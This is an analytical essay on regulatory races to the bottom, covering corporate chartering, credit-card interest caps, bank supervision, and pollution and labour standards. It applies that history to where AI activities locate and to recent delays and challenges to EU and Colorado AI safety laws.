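In the nineteenth century most states limited what a company could do and barred it from owning shares in other companies. New Jersey began to drop these limits in the late 1880s and rewrote its company law in 1896. Grandy (1989), in *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929*, describes an exchange in which the state loosened its law and companies paid it incorporation fees and franchise taxes. Standard Oil and US Steel both registered there, and the fees and taxes helped New Jersey pay off its debts by the early 1900s. Much of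 the harm fell on people outside the state, because the law helped rival firms merge into giants and left customers across the country with fewer sellers.

Delaware copied New Jersey's liberal company law in 1899. In 1913, Governor Woodrow Wilson reversed New Jersey's approach with seven acts, known as the Seven Sisters, that restricted monopolies and holding companies (companies that exist to own others). New Jersey repealed the acts less than five years later, but too late to recover its position, according to California Corporate & Securities Law's *SB 75 May Prove To Be Delaware's Seven Sisters* (2015). The companies that had registered in Delaware stayed there.

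*Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) blames the Seven Sisters laws for companies leaving New Jersey, while Grandy links Delaware's rise to changes in New Jersey's economic structure. Both could be right, because a state with other sources of income risks less by passing laws that companies dislike. Delaware still depends on company fees. Its franchise tax provides about a fifth of the state's general revenue, and other company fees bring the share to more than a quarter. About two-thirds of the 500 largest US companies are registered there.

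Any state can copy Delaware's statute, so loose law alone can't explain why Delaware has led for a century. When New Jersey loosened its law again, it only matched what Delaware already offered. Companies also value Delaware's specialist judges and long record of rulings, which make the outcome of a dispute easier to predict.

### Cary against Winter

William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware was leading a "race for the bottom". He reasoned that because managers largely decide where a company registers, a state that wants registration fees will favour managers over shareholders. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

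Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in badly governed companies, which implies that managers can't ignore shareholders for long. A company with cheap shares raises less money, and a buyer can take it over and dismiss its managers. On this view, Delaware won because its law made companies more valuable.

Robert Daines tested the two theories in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001). He found that between 1981 and 1996 Delaware companies had a higher market value, relative to the cost of replacing their assets, than similar companies registered elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian extended the period in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) and found that small Delaware companies were worth 2% to 3% more from 1991 to 1996 but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no difference in any year from 1991 to 2002.

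These results count against Cary's argument, which implies that Delaware companies should be worth less. They also give Winter's argument little support for the years after 1996. But the studies can only show whether Delaware's law is better or worse than other states' law. If every state had relaxed its rules to the same level, the studies would show no difference, even if shareholders everywhere were worse off.

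Winter's argument also applies only to people who can protect themselves by paying less. An investor who distrusts a company's managers can offer less for its shares, but a resident who breathes a factory's exhaust has no such price to lower.

### Delaware's 2025 law

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion, and that June Tesla moved its registration to Texas. Other companies talked of leaving too, and Delaware responded in March 2025 with the law SB 21. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) describes the law as an answer to talk of a "DExit" wave. The law firm Potter Anderson, which represented the state in the later court case, says officials stressed the need to protect franchise revenue.

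SB 21 makes it harder for shareholders to challenge deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest. Suppose a founder controls a listed company and sells it another business that he owns. If an informed committee of disinterested directors approves the sale, the other shareholders generally can no longer win damages or have a court undo it, as Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*. The law also narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records, which they often need in order to discover a bad deal.

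Opponents of SB 21, which amended Section 144 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, called it unconstitutional (Neff, Gerber and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, 2026). The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 27 February 2026. The judges also accepted that it could extinguish claims shareholders had acquired before it passed (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026).

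In what was close to a textbook race, a company left Delaware, others threatened to follow, and the state relaxed a rule, citing the threat as a reason. Two months later, Texas let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, that shareholders must own before suing on the company's behalf. Companies continued to leave Delaware despite its concession, including Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, which announced a move to Texas in November 2025.

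### How South Dakota won Citibank

Before 1978, 37 US states capped the interest and fees on credit cards, most of them at less than 18% a year, according to Demos' *Credit Card Industry Practices*. The caps protected borrowers, and a bank that lent only in its own state could not avoid them.

A Nebraska bank began offering credit cards in Minnesota at interest rates above Minnesota's limit, and a Minneapolis bank, Marquette, sued to stop it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a national bank could charge any interest rate its home state allowed, wherever the customer lived. Congress extended the same right to state-chartered banks in 1980.

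Vanatta (2015), in *Citibank, Credit Cards, and the Local Politics of National Consumer Finance, 1968–1991*, explains why Citibank needed the ruling. In June 1978 the average card issuer earned 19% on its outstanding balances. It spent 7.7% on processing, 1.7% on fraud and bad debts, and 7% on the money it lent, which left a profit of 2.6%. By the next year Citibank expected to pay more than 10% for the money it lent. With the other items unchanged, that would turn the profit into a loss of more than 0.4%. New York's legislators refused to raise their cap on interest rates, so Citibank could not charge more to cover the loss.

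Citibank looked for a state with a high limit on interest rates or none. It also needed an invitation, because federal law let states keep out banks from other states. Missouri had more workers, but its bankers blocked the move. South Dakota had just abolished its interest-rate cap at the request of local banks, which had not known of Citibank's plans. In March 1980 its legislature voted 97–3 to let Citibank in, on condition that the new bank would not compete for local customers, which protected the state's own bankers. Removing the cap and admitting Citibank weakened protection for borrowers nationwide.

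Within a year, Delaware passed a similar law that required each new bank to employ at least 100 people and offered lower tax rates on larger profits. Together the two states, each with fewer than a million people, accounted for half of the growth in US bank card lending between 1980 and 1987, according to the Chicago Fed's *Small States Teach a Big Banking Lesson* (1988). Bank employment grew by 347% in Delaware and 75% in South Dakota, compared with 7% nationally. Yearly state and local income taxes from banks rose from $2.4 million to $39.5 million in Delaware and from $3.2 million to $27.2 million in South Dakota. Citibank alone employed 3,462 people in South Dakota.

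### The states that followed

Vanatta reports that 44 states had loosened or lifted their interest-rate caps by 1983. Some acted because banks threatened to leave. The Chicago Fed's figures for five Midwestern states suggest that the states that followed others in loosening their caps gained little from it.

| State | Limit on card interest | Bank employment, 1980–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Abolished in 1981 | Fell by 1,998 |
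| Indiana | Raised from 18% to 21% in 1982 | Rose by 1.5% |
| Iowa | Abolished in 1984 | Fell |
| Michigan | Kept at 1.5% a month | Fell by 4.2% |
| Wisconsin | Kept at 18% | Rose by 4.6% |

Wisconsin did best and Michigan lost jobs, though both kept their caps. Several large Michigan banks opened card subsidiaries in Delaware and other states, so Michigan probably lost some jobs because of its cap. But mergers and local recessions also affected these totals, and five states are too few to separate the causes. Iowa's largest card issuer nearly doubled its staff, from 581 to 1,004, after it brought together card processing from three states in 1981, three years before Iowa abolished its cap.

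South Dakota also made a further concession to keep Citibank. In 1991 it cut the tax rate on bank income above $500 million, a level that only Citibank approached, because some legislators worried that Delaware or Nevada might tempt the bank away. Citibank had made no threat to leave, and the state was raising other taxes that year to close a budget gap. Citibank stayed, and South Dakota News Watch lists it among several large card companies that still operate there.

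### What happened to borrowers

People in other states had no vote on these changes. By 2003, almost three-quarters of US card loans came from states that together had 4% of the population, according to Vanatta. Revolving debt, which is mostly card debt, doubled between 1980 and 1985 and passed $1 trillion in 2008.

The growth in card debt overstates the growth in unsecured borrowing, because cards partly replaced older instalment loans. Livshits, MacGee and Tertilt (2007), in *Accounting for the Rise in Consumer Bankruptcies*, estimate that total unsecured debt rose from about 5% of household income in the early 1980s to 9% in the late 1990s. Over the same period, the share of households filing for the main type of personal bankruptcy each year rose from 0.25% to 0.83%.

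To estimate how far an interest cap could have held bankruptcies down, Livshits and colleagues modelled households that borrow, suffer setbacks such as medical bills, and sometimes default. Even a cap of 7%, barely above the cost of a risk-free loan, reduced yearly filings only from 0.83% to 0.54%, about halfway back to their early-1980s level. Removing such a cap should also have raised average interest rates after inflation, but these hardly changed. Canada had a similar surge in bankruptcies without lifting caps at that time. Livshits and colleagues conclude that the end of the caps was not a significant cause in itself, and that cheaper lending and a lower cost of going bankrupt explain the rise better.

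The Canadian comparison is the most persuasive part because it doesn't depend on the simulation. The simulation assumes that most bankruptcies follow bad luck, which limits how many can result from easy credit.

*Personal Bankruptcy and Credit Market Competition* (Dick and Lehnert, 2007) studies a related relaxation, in which states opened their markets to outside banks. Lending and bankruptcies both rose afterwards, but banks lost a smaller share of their loans. Dick and Lehnert infer that the newcomers judged risk better and lent to households that banks had previously refused. Some of those households later went bankrupt, but many others gained access to credit, so a count of bankruptcies overstates the protection that people lost.

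There was still some loss. After the financial crisis, Congress restricted card fees and some interest rate increases through the CARD Act of 2009. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues estimated in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015) that the act saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year, with no sign that banks charged more interest or lent less in response. Congress did not restore a general cap on interest rates. Colorado is trying to opt out of the rules that let state-chartered banks from other states charge its borrowers the rates allowed in the banks' home states. The case was still in the courts in June 2026, when RealClearMarkets' *Courts Must Opt Out of Colorado's Efforts to Destroy State Banks* (2026) urged judges to stop the attempt.

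### Light supervision in London and Iceland

In banking, governments mainly relaxed enforcement. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was proud of its light-touch supervision, and ministers encouraged it. Foreign banks expanded in London, and before the financial crisis financial firms paid more than a fifth of British corporation tax. In January 2007 a report for New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer warned that New York was losing business to London and cited Britain's lighter supervision as an advantage.

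Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, later told a parliamentary committee that politicians had pressed the regulator to go easy. Risk.net's *FSA chair blames government for light-touch regulation* reported that he considered the light touch a mistake in retrospect. By then the government was rescuing banks. The National Audit Office found that government support peaked at £1,162 billion, mostly in guarantees, with £133 billion in cash.

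*The Turner Review*, the March 2009 inquiry by the regulator (the FSA), blamed the banking crisis on more than light supervision. According to Risk.net's *Turner report published*, it identified three underlying causes: imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and serious flaws in the rules on banks' capital and cash reserves. Many of those rules were international, so London had not weakened them to win business.

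Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows how the causes combined. It failed because investors in the markets that funded it stopped lending, which no British supervisor could have prevented. But a stricter supervisor could have kept the bank from relying so heavily on those markets. Spain, whose central bank was known for close supervision, also had a property crash. Light supervision probably made Britain's losses larger, but the country would have had a severe crisis anyway.

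Iceland's own weaknesses explain more of its collapse. A commission appointed by parliament reported in 2010 that the three main banks had grown twentyfold in seven years and that supervisors had not kept up. The banks had become far too large for a country of about 320,000 people to rescue. The global financial crisis determined when they failed, but they could hardly have survived any serious loss of confidence.

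The Icelandic bank Landsbanki collected about £4.5 billion from British savers through internet accounts called Icesave. European rules let it operate in Britain as a branch, which left Iceland's supervisor to judge whether the whole bank was sound. When it failed in October 2008, Iceland could not immediately pay the deposit insurance it owed. The British government and Britain's own compensation scheme paid savers instead, including £800 million that no scheme covered. The bank's estate finished repaying Britain in 2016, though this was far from certain in 2008.

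The reversal was quick. The Turner Review called for "major changes in regulation and in supervisory approach" (The Global Treasurer, *The FSA Publishes 'The Turner Review'*, 2009), and Britain abolished the FSA in 2013. In 2023 Parliament gave the FSA's successors a secondary duty to support growth and international competitiveness.

### How much money followed lighter rules

*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) provides the best evidence that banks moved money in response to rules. The paper tracks lending and other claims by banks from 26 countries on borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007, and compares them with surveys of each country's banking rules. Money tended to flow from countries with strict rules to countries with lenient ones. Other things being equal, foreign banks' claims grew 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the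 country with the fewest limits on banks' activities than in the one with the most. Over eleven years, that compounds to a difference of about 28%.

Lenient rules attracted much more money to rich countries that protected property and creditors well, where banks already wanted to lend, than to countries with weak courts. This fits both the argument that other factors come first and the reply that rules can matter once those factors are in place.

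Cause and effect may also run the other way, with governments changing their rules because money is arriving. Houston and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting each country's rules from characteristics such as its latitude and ethnic make-up, and got similar results. This helps only if those characteristics affect bank lending solely through the rules, which is doubtful. The study also cannot show whether the lending was new or diverted from elsewhere.

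Bank takeovers follow the same pattern. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examined 916 cross-border deals and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger rules than their targets did. Karolyi argues that some of this arbitrage may be harmless. A well-run bank from a strict country might improve the one it buys, but it might also be looking for a place to take risks its own supervisor forbids.

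### Small winners and distant losers

| Race | Winners | What they gained | Who bore the cost | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | New Jersey, then Delaware | Taxes and fees | Customers of the merged firms; perhaps shareholders | New Jersey tightened in 1913, then gave up |
| Credit cards | South Dakota and Delaware | Jobs and taxes | Some borrowers, mostly in other states | Federal limits on fees in 2009, no general cap |
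| Banking | Britain and Iceland, until 2008 | Jobs and taxes | Their own taxpayers, and at first Britain for Icesave | Stricter supervision after 2008 |

Small states won the first two races because they had little to lose. If higher card rates had cost Americans $1 billion a year, South Dakota, with about 0.3% of the US population in 1980, would have lost $3 million, far less than the $24 million rise in its yearly taxes from banks. New York, with almost 8% of the population, would have lost $78 million. In the two-country model, the value of protection, p, was small for the state that decided and large for the country.

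The Marquette ruling then weakened interest-rate caps in other states. Once banks in South Dakota could lend to New Yorkers at any rate, New York's cap protected only the customers of banks that stayed in New York. A state that kept its cap could lose jobs and still leave most borrowers unprotected, which explains why so many states relaxed theirs without gaining much.

Whether a government reverses a relaxation depends partly on where the harm appears. Britain and Iceland tightened supervision after their own taxpayers and savers suffered. South Dakota has had no such reason to tighten its rules, and Congress, which answers to borrowers in every state, imposed limits instead after a national crisis. New Jersey, the exception, tightened its law without a crisis at home and lost the most by acting alone.

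### Why a data centre is not a charter

In all three races, a firm could do business elsewhere under its home rules. Delaware law governs the directors of a company incorporated there, even if they work in California. South Dakota's law covered loans that its banks made in New York, and Iceland's supervisor was responsible for an Icelandic bank that took deposits in Britain. Many rules on AI work differently, since a company that moves its headquarters must still follow EU and Japanese privacy law and the pollution rules that apply at its plants.

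A company can also move its registration by filing paperwork, but it cannot easily move a finished data centre. Citibank's card business fell between the two, since it needed only an office building, telephones and a few thousand workers. It could still leave after arriving, and South Dakota cut its taxes for fear that it would. A government has more bargaining power once a data centre is built, but the owner knows this and may ask for long-term guarantees before building.

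Another difference is that a data centre's noise and exhaust mostly affect people who live nearby and can vote against it, while most of the cardholders who paid South Dakota's rates lived in other states and could not vote there. Southaven's turbines are a partial exception because some of the people nearby live across the state line in Memphis and cannot vote in Mississippi.

Like a company charter, some AI activity is easy to move to another jurisdiction. A start-up can register abroad, and a developer can rent computers in another country for a single training run. If the law depends on where the training takes place, as copyright law generally does, a small country with few authors could relax it, and foreign authors would bear most of the loss.

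## How earlier races over pollution and labour standards turned out

Pollution and labour rules apply where a plant is located, so a manufacturer has to move to come under another state's law, whereas card lenders in effect adopted South Dakota's without moving. This makes pollution and labour rules, which economists have studied for decades, a better guide than lending rules to data centres and chip plants.

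In debates over pollution and labour standards, it is easy to confuse whether firms move to places with weaker rules with whether governments weaken their rules in response to each other. Lenient places can gain investment without starting a race if other governments don't react. Governments may also weaken rules in response to threats that firms would never carry out, in which case people lose protection and hardly any investment moves.

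### Whether polluting firms move

Early studies compared places at a single point in time and mostly found that strict environmental rules made little difference to trade or plant location. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) showed how such comparisons mislead. The United States bought polluting goods from Canada, a rich country with presumably strict rules, and cleaner goods from Mexico, so rules seemed not to matter. But Canada probably had an advantage in industries based on natural resources, which tend to pollute, and Mexico in labour-intensive industries. These advantages could hide the effect of the rules.

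Levinson and Taylor followed about 130 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986 to see whether imports grew most where the cost of controlling pollution rose most. That cost averaged 1.2% of value added (roughly, an industry's sales minus what it pays for materials). It ranged from 0.025% for magazine publishers to 11.8% for producers of metals such as copper and aluminium. Halving the cost would save the average industry 0.6% of value added and the metal producers 5.9%.

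Imports grew most in the industries where pollution control costs rose most. The table gives the central estimates for a typical industry, in 1982 dollars. Net imports are imports minus exports.

| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| **Average industry** | | |
| Rise in net imports due to control costs | $14m | $79m |
| Growth in two-way trade | $154m | $601m |
| **The 20 industries whose costs rose most** | | |
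| Rise in net imports due to control costs | $82m | $453m |
| Growth in two-way trade | $143m | $595m |

The effect equals about a tenth of the growth in trade for the average industry and more than half for the 20 most affected industries. Levinson and Taylor warn that the second figure may be inaccurate because it applies an average relationship to extreme cases.

The estimates also depend on a disputed step. If the dirtiest factories close or move abroad, their costs disappear from the national figures, and an industry under strict rules can appear to spend little on pollution control. Levinson and Taylor therefore predicted each industry's costs from the incomes and pollution levels of the states where it was concentrated. This works only if incomes and pollution levels affect trade solely through pollution-control costs, and the predictors failed a standard statistical test of that assumption.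 Without this step, the average effects fall to $6 million for Mexico and $53 million for Canada. These smaller figures are safer to quote and still show an effect.

Studies of plant location within the United States have found similar results. Under the Clean Air Act, a county whose air fails a federal standard faces stricter rules than one whose air passes. *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet, 2013) reviews research that compares the two groups of counties. Becker and Henderson found that failing the standard cut the expected number of new plants by 26% to 45% in four polluting industries. Greenstone, using 1.75 million plant records, estimated that counties under the stricter rules lost about 600,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987 compared with the others.

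The 600,000 figure is the difference between two groups of counties. Like other comparisons of this kind, it double-counts any job that moved from a strict county to a lenient one, so the national loss may have been much smaller.

Other findings suggest that these effects are small. Research that Millimet cites found that weaker environmental policy explained 7% of the growth of US companies' foreign affiliates between 1999 and 2003 in the 20 countries where they expanded most. US imports also became cleaner on average over decades when American pollution rules became much stricter, which suggests that those rules did not dominate decisions about where to produce. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato also found small effects, which were strongest in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

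### How to test whether governments react

To find out whether governments follow each other, researchers estimate how closely one government's standard tracks the standards of its competitors. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), by the political scientist David Konisky, sets out the usual equation, which in words is:

state's own enforcement = δ × average enforcement in competing states + the state's own characteristics + state effect + year effect + unexplained remainder

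One possible measure of enforcement is the number of inspections per regulated plant. Konisky treats states in the same economic region as competitors and gives more weight to those with more people. The state effect controls for a state's permanent characteristics, and the year effect for anything that affects all states at once. A positive δ (delta) means that a state's enforcement rises and falls with that of its competitors, while a δ of zero means that states ignore each other.

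Suppose δ is 0.5 and only Ohio and Indiana compete. Ohio cuts 10 inspections for reasons of its own. Indiana responds by cutting 5, Ohio then cuts another 2.5, and so on. In total, Ohio cuts about 13 inspections and Indiana about 7. The cuts shrink at each step, so this race stops long before either state abandons inspections. The cuts would continue without limit only if δ were 1 or more. The same arithmetic applies when states add inspections, so a positive δ doesn't show whether they are weakening or strengthening their rules.

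Shared shocks can make states appear to compete when they don't. If a recession in the Midwest reduces tax revenue in two states, both may lay off inspectors, and enforcement will fall in both even if neither knows what the other is doing. Year effects in a regression control for a national recession but not a regional one.

Another problem is that Ohio and Indiana influence each other. Researchers usually deal with both problems by predicting Indiana's enforcement from characteristics such as its income, population density and urbanisation, which should affect Ohio's enforcement only through Indiana's. If Ohio's enforcement tracks these predictions, Ohio is probably reacting to Indiana. This is more convincing for population density than for income, because a boom in Indiana can raise sales and tax revenue in Ohio directly.

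Even a sound estimate of δ cannot show why governments follow each other. Millimet lists three possible reasons, all of which produce the same pattern in the data: governments compete for investment, pollution crosses their borders, or voters judge them by comparison with their neighbours.

A study of one policy can also miss competition that spreads to other policies. *Chasing the Smokestack* (Fredriksson, List and Millimet, 2003) examined environmental rules, taxes and public spending together, and found that US states responded to each other across these policy areas as well as within them. A state whose neighbour weakens a pollution rule may keep its own rule and cut a tax instead.

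### Strict neighbours and lax neighbours

In a race to the bottom, a state can be expected to react when a competitor with laxer rules threatens to draw firms away, but it has no reason to react when a stricter competitor becomes stricter still. Researchers therefore estimate responses to laxer and stricter competitors separately.

Studies of US states have reached conflicting conclusions about how competition between states affects environmental standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) judged how strict 48 states were by what manufacturers there spent on pollution control, adjusted for each state's mix of industries. States followed stricter competitors but not laxer ones, which suggests a race to the top. They responded to adjacent states within two years and to more distant ones within five. A related test found no sign that other states followed California, known for its strict car-emission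 rules, more than they followed any other state.

Woods (2006) found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface mining rules only if their neighbours' enforcement was laxer. States can compete for mining even though coal deposits are fixed, because companies can choose which state to mine in. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) examined how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste. When competitors increased enforcement by 10%, a state increased its own by 5% to 15%, and states responded to strict and lax competitors alike.

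| Study | Measure | Period | Whom states followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet | Firms' spending on pollution control | 1977–94 | Stricter states |
| Woods | Violations and closure orders per mine | 1987–99 | Laxer states |
| Konisky | Inspections and penalties for air, water and waste | 1985–2000 | Both |

The top of Konisky's range is hard to take literally. If every state responded to a 10% change in other states with a 15% change of its own, a small cut in one state would lead to ever larger cuts in all of them. Shared pressures or imprecise estimates probably explain part of the high figure.

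Some of the disagreement may come from the measures used. Spending on pollution control depends on companies as well as governments. A manufacturer that designs a cleaner plant for a strict state may build the same design in a lenient one, which would raise spending in both even if the lenient state's rules stayed the same. Officials control inspections and penalties more directly, so I would normally trust those measures more on this question, though they can also fall because plants have started to comply.

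Newer research gives more support to the idea of a race to the bottom. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, studied state enforcement of surface-mining and air-pollution rules over 35 years. They found that states responded more to competing states with weaker enforcement than to those with stricter enforcement, as the theory predicts, which revises Konisky's earlier result. In surface mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

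Many US states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate emissions more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, compared when states adopted these laws and how much they covered, and concluded that economic competition between states drove their spread. Such a law stops the agency from responding to a new source of pollution before the federal government does, even if it weakens no existing rule when it passes.

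Some evidence still doesn't fit the race-to-the-bottom theory well. In the 1980s the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy, which should have intensified any race to weaken standards. Studies that Millimet reviews found that this did not raise emissions of sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, and that states responded to each other about as much as before. Emissions might have fallen faster without the change, so these findings are stronger evidence against a collapse in standards than against a slow erosion.

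The theory also predicts that states with small, slow-growing economies and mobile, polluting industries will react most. Konisky tested all four traits and found modest support only for size. In several cases, only the states with the least to fear from competition reacted. Polluting firms may respond more when they can move easily, but there is little sign that governments distinguish between firms that can leave and those that can't.

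### What regulators believe

Officials' beliefs help explain why governments react more consistently than firms relocate. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* reports Konisky's 2005 survey, which was sent to 1,459 state environmental managers and answered by about a third. According to Millimet, more than 60% of respondents said other states' actions influenced their own state's, though only a little over 10% called the influence significant. More than 70% thought environmental rules were fairly or very important to firms choosing a site, but they ranked labour, transport, taxes and closeness to customers higher.

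Almost 60% of respondents said that concern about industry had played a fairly or very important part in discouraging a stricter standard. Just over 25% said the same about decisions to allow more pollution. Competition may therefore do more to prevent new protections than to remove existing ones, and a study that counts only relaxations would miss the protections that were prevented.

These officials may have been right about firms. A regulator who loses one visible factory may face angry politicians, even if the rule barely affected total investment. Such caution can make sense for the regulator but leave residents worse off.

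### Whether countries follow each other's labour standards down

Governments have a similar choice with labour rules, since they can repeal a right or keep it in law and ignore violations. *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) tested whether governments reacted to one another's labour standards, using data from 135 countries over 17 years. When standards fell elsewhere, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was clearer for how countries treated labour rights in practice than for their labour laws.

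An earlier version of the paper, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), estimates how strongly 148 developing countries responded to falling labour standards elsewhere between 1985 and 2002. It scores each country's standards using an index of 37 kinds of violation, such as barring workers from forming a union, bargaining collectively or striking. A fall of one standard deviation in other countries' standards, weighted by the size of their economies, lowered a country's own by 3.8%. That is roughly one point for the average developing country, which scored about 26. Scores in developed countries reached 76.5. Countries whose standards were already weak reacted most.

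Both laws and practices worsened over the period. Davies and Vadlamannati argue that a shared trend cannot explain their result, because laws followed a similar trend without showing the same response. This argument is reasonable against a general decline but weaker against a change that affected only the practice score, such as monitors everywhere getting better at recording violations. The index also leaves out minimum wages and individual working conditions, so it provides little evidence about limits on working hours.

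Competition does not necessarily lower standards overall. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, by Im and McLaren, presents a theoretical model in which opening to the world economy raises incomes, and richer countries choose stricter standards. When more countries join, standards can worsen or improve, depending on which countries compete with each other. A draft by Im and McLaren (2021) found no strong evidence in preliminary data that globalisation either worsened or improved standards. It also cites reasons strong labour rights might attract companies, including a more skilled workforce and a better reputation with customers.

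Research on whether investors prefer weak labour rules is divided. Davies and Vadlamannati cite three studies in which stricter standards deterred foreign investment and two that dispute it. William Olney's 2013 study of employment protection, meaning rules on matters such as dismissal, has one of the clearer results. Countries that loosened these rules received more foreign investment, particularly of the more mobile kinds, and Olney also found signs that countries undercut each other. These findings are evidence of a race to loosen employment protection, but they do not show whether workers lost more than the investment brought.

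### Jobs and rights in Madagascar's export zone

Madagascar's export zone shows how hard that last comparison is. Around 1990 the government began offering exporters relief from taxes and customs duties, and clothing manufacturers hired many women in the capital, Antananarivo. The economists Peter Glick and François Roubaud used repeated labour-force surveys to compare these jobs with others in the city. Women with little schooling earned more in the zone than in the informal work they would probably have done otherwise, and men and women with similar qualifications earned similar pay. Benefits were similar to or better than those in other formal jobs. But employees worked very long hours, and many soon left.

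How much protection workers lost by entering the zone depended on what they had before, as well as on conditions inside it. A woman who had been selling goods on the street lost little, because labour law had hardly reached her. Someone who gave up a secure factory job for the same position would have lost more. The researchers and temporary workers in South Korea's planned zones would also have more to lose than the street seller, because they already have enforceable rights.

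The zone is also not evidence that weak labour rules create jobs. Tax relief, low wages and access to foreign markets could each have attracted the manufacturers. To isolate the effect of labour rules, researchers would need to compare it with a zone that offered the same tax relief but kept ordinary working hours.

### Which AI activities are most exposed

In these studies, rules do affect where firms invest, but usually only modestly. The effects are larger where a rule adds a lot to a firm's costs and the firm can choose another site. Faure (2023) argues that environmental rules account for only a small part of the cost of an investment, so a government that offers lenient standards may attract no investment. Relaxing a rule should therefore affect where an AI activity locates only if the rule is expensive for that activity and it can go elsewhere.

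A data centre that generates its own power comes close to meeting both conditions. Waiting for a permit can delay its opening by a year, which removed almost all the profit in the earlier example, and the developer can compare states before building. The developer can move temporary turbines even after the data centre is built. Air rules affect a grid-connected data centre less, because they apply mainly to its backup engines.

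Data labelling, in which workers tag images or rate a model's answers, resembles the clothing trade. Labour is most of the cost, the work needs little equipment, and a developer can move a contract to another country without moving a factory. If governments compete for this work, the studies of labour standards suggest checking first whether those governments enforce workers' rights to organise.

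Chip plants are a mixed case because they handle hazardous chemicals but also have enormous fixed costs, which Konisky treats as a sign that an industry cannot easily move. Governments can therefore compete for them mainly before construction. Research laboratories are less affected by the limits on working hours that South Korea has debated, since teams at Samsung and SK hynix averaged less than 52 hours a week even when they were allowed to work more.

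For the exposed activities, a list of new laws would miss much of what matters, including changes in enforcement. Konisky took inspection and penalty counts from a federal enforcement database, and researchers could do the same for data centres with their own turbines. They could compare inspections per site before and after a neighbouring state wins a large project. If inspections fell at data centres but not at other plants in the same state, a general budget cut would be an unlikely explanation.

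## What has happened to AI safety laws under competitive pressure

In Konisky's survey of state environmental officials, worry about industry had blocked stricter rules more often than it loosened existing ones. Both can happen to a single AI safety law, because legislators have mostly rewritten these laws after the first vote but before companies must comply.

Some AI safety laws cover software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Others cover frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and aim to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Politicians have argued against both kinds of law on competitive grounds, with different results.

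### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that supply them must manage risks, test for accuracy and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

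The European Commission proposed a pause mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. These standards set out in detail how a company can meet each duty. Without them, a company can still try to comply, but it has to guess which tests an authority will accept. Competition also played a part, since Mario Draghi had called for a pause on competitiveness grounds two months before the proposal.

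The Commission first wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, with the later dates only as a limit, as one would expect if missing standards were the only problem. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which gives companies more certainty but means the duties won't apply until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early. Missing standards also can't explain why the Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI.

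The delay did not apply to the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which are the part most relevant to catastrophic risk and include extra duties for the most capable models. The EU began enforcing these rules in August 2026.

The same amendment made the Act stricter by banning "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

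### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in May 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Governor Jared Polis signed it, but wrote to legislators that a patchwork of state rules could "tamper innovation and defer competition", as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. He later supported a federal moratorium on laws like the one he had signed, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law*.

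Legislators tried to amend Colorado's AI Act in 2025 and failed. They did postpone its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and two weeks later the US Justice Department asked to join the case. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the department's request as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an order President Trump signed in December 2025.

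The federal government based its legal case on equal protection, not investment. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that Colorado violated this constitutional guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional disparities while exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity. But one official also argued that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation".

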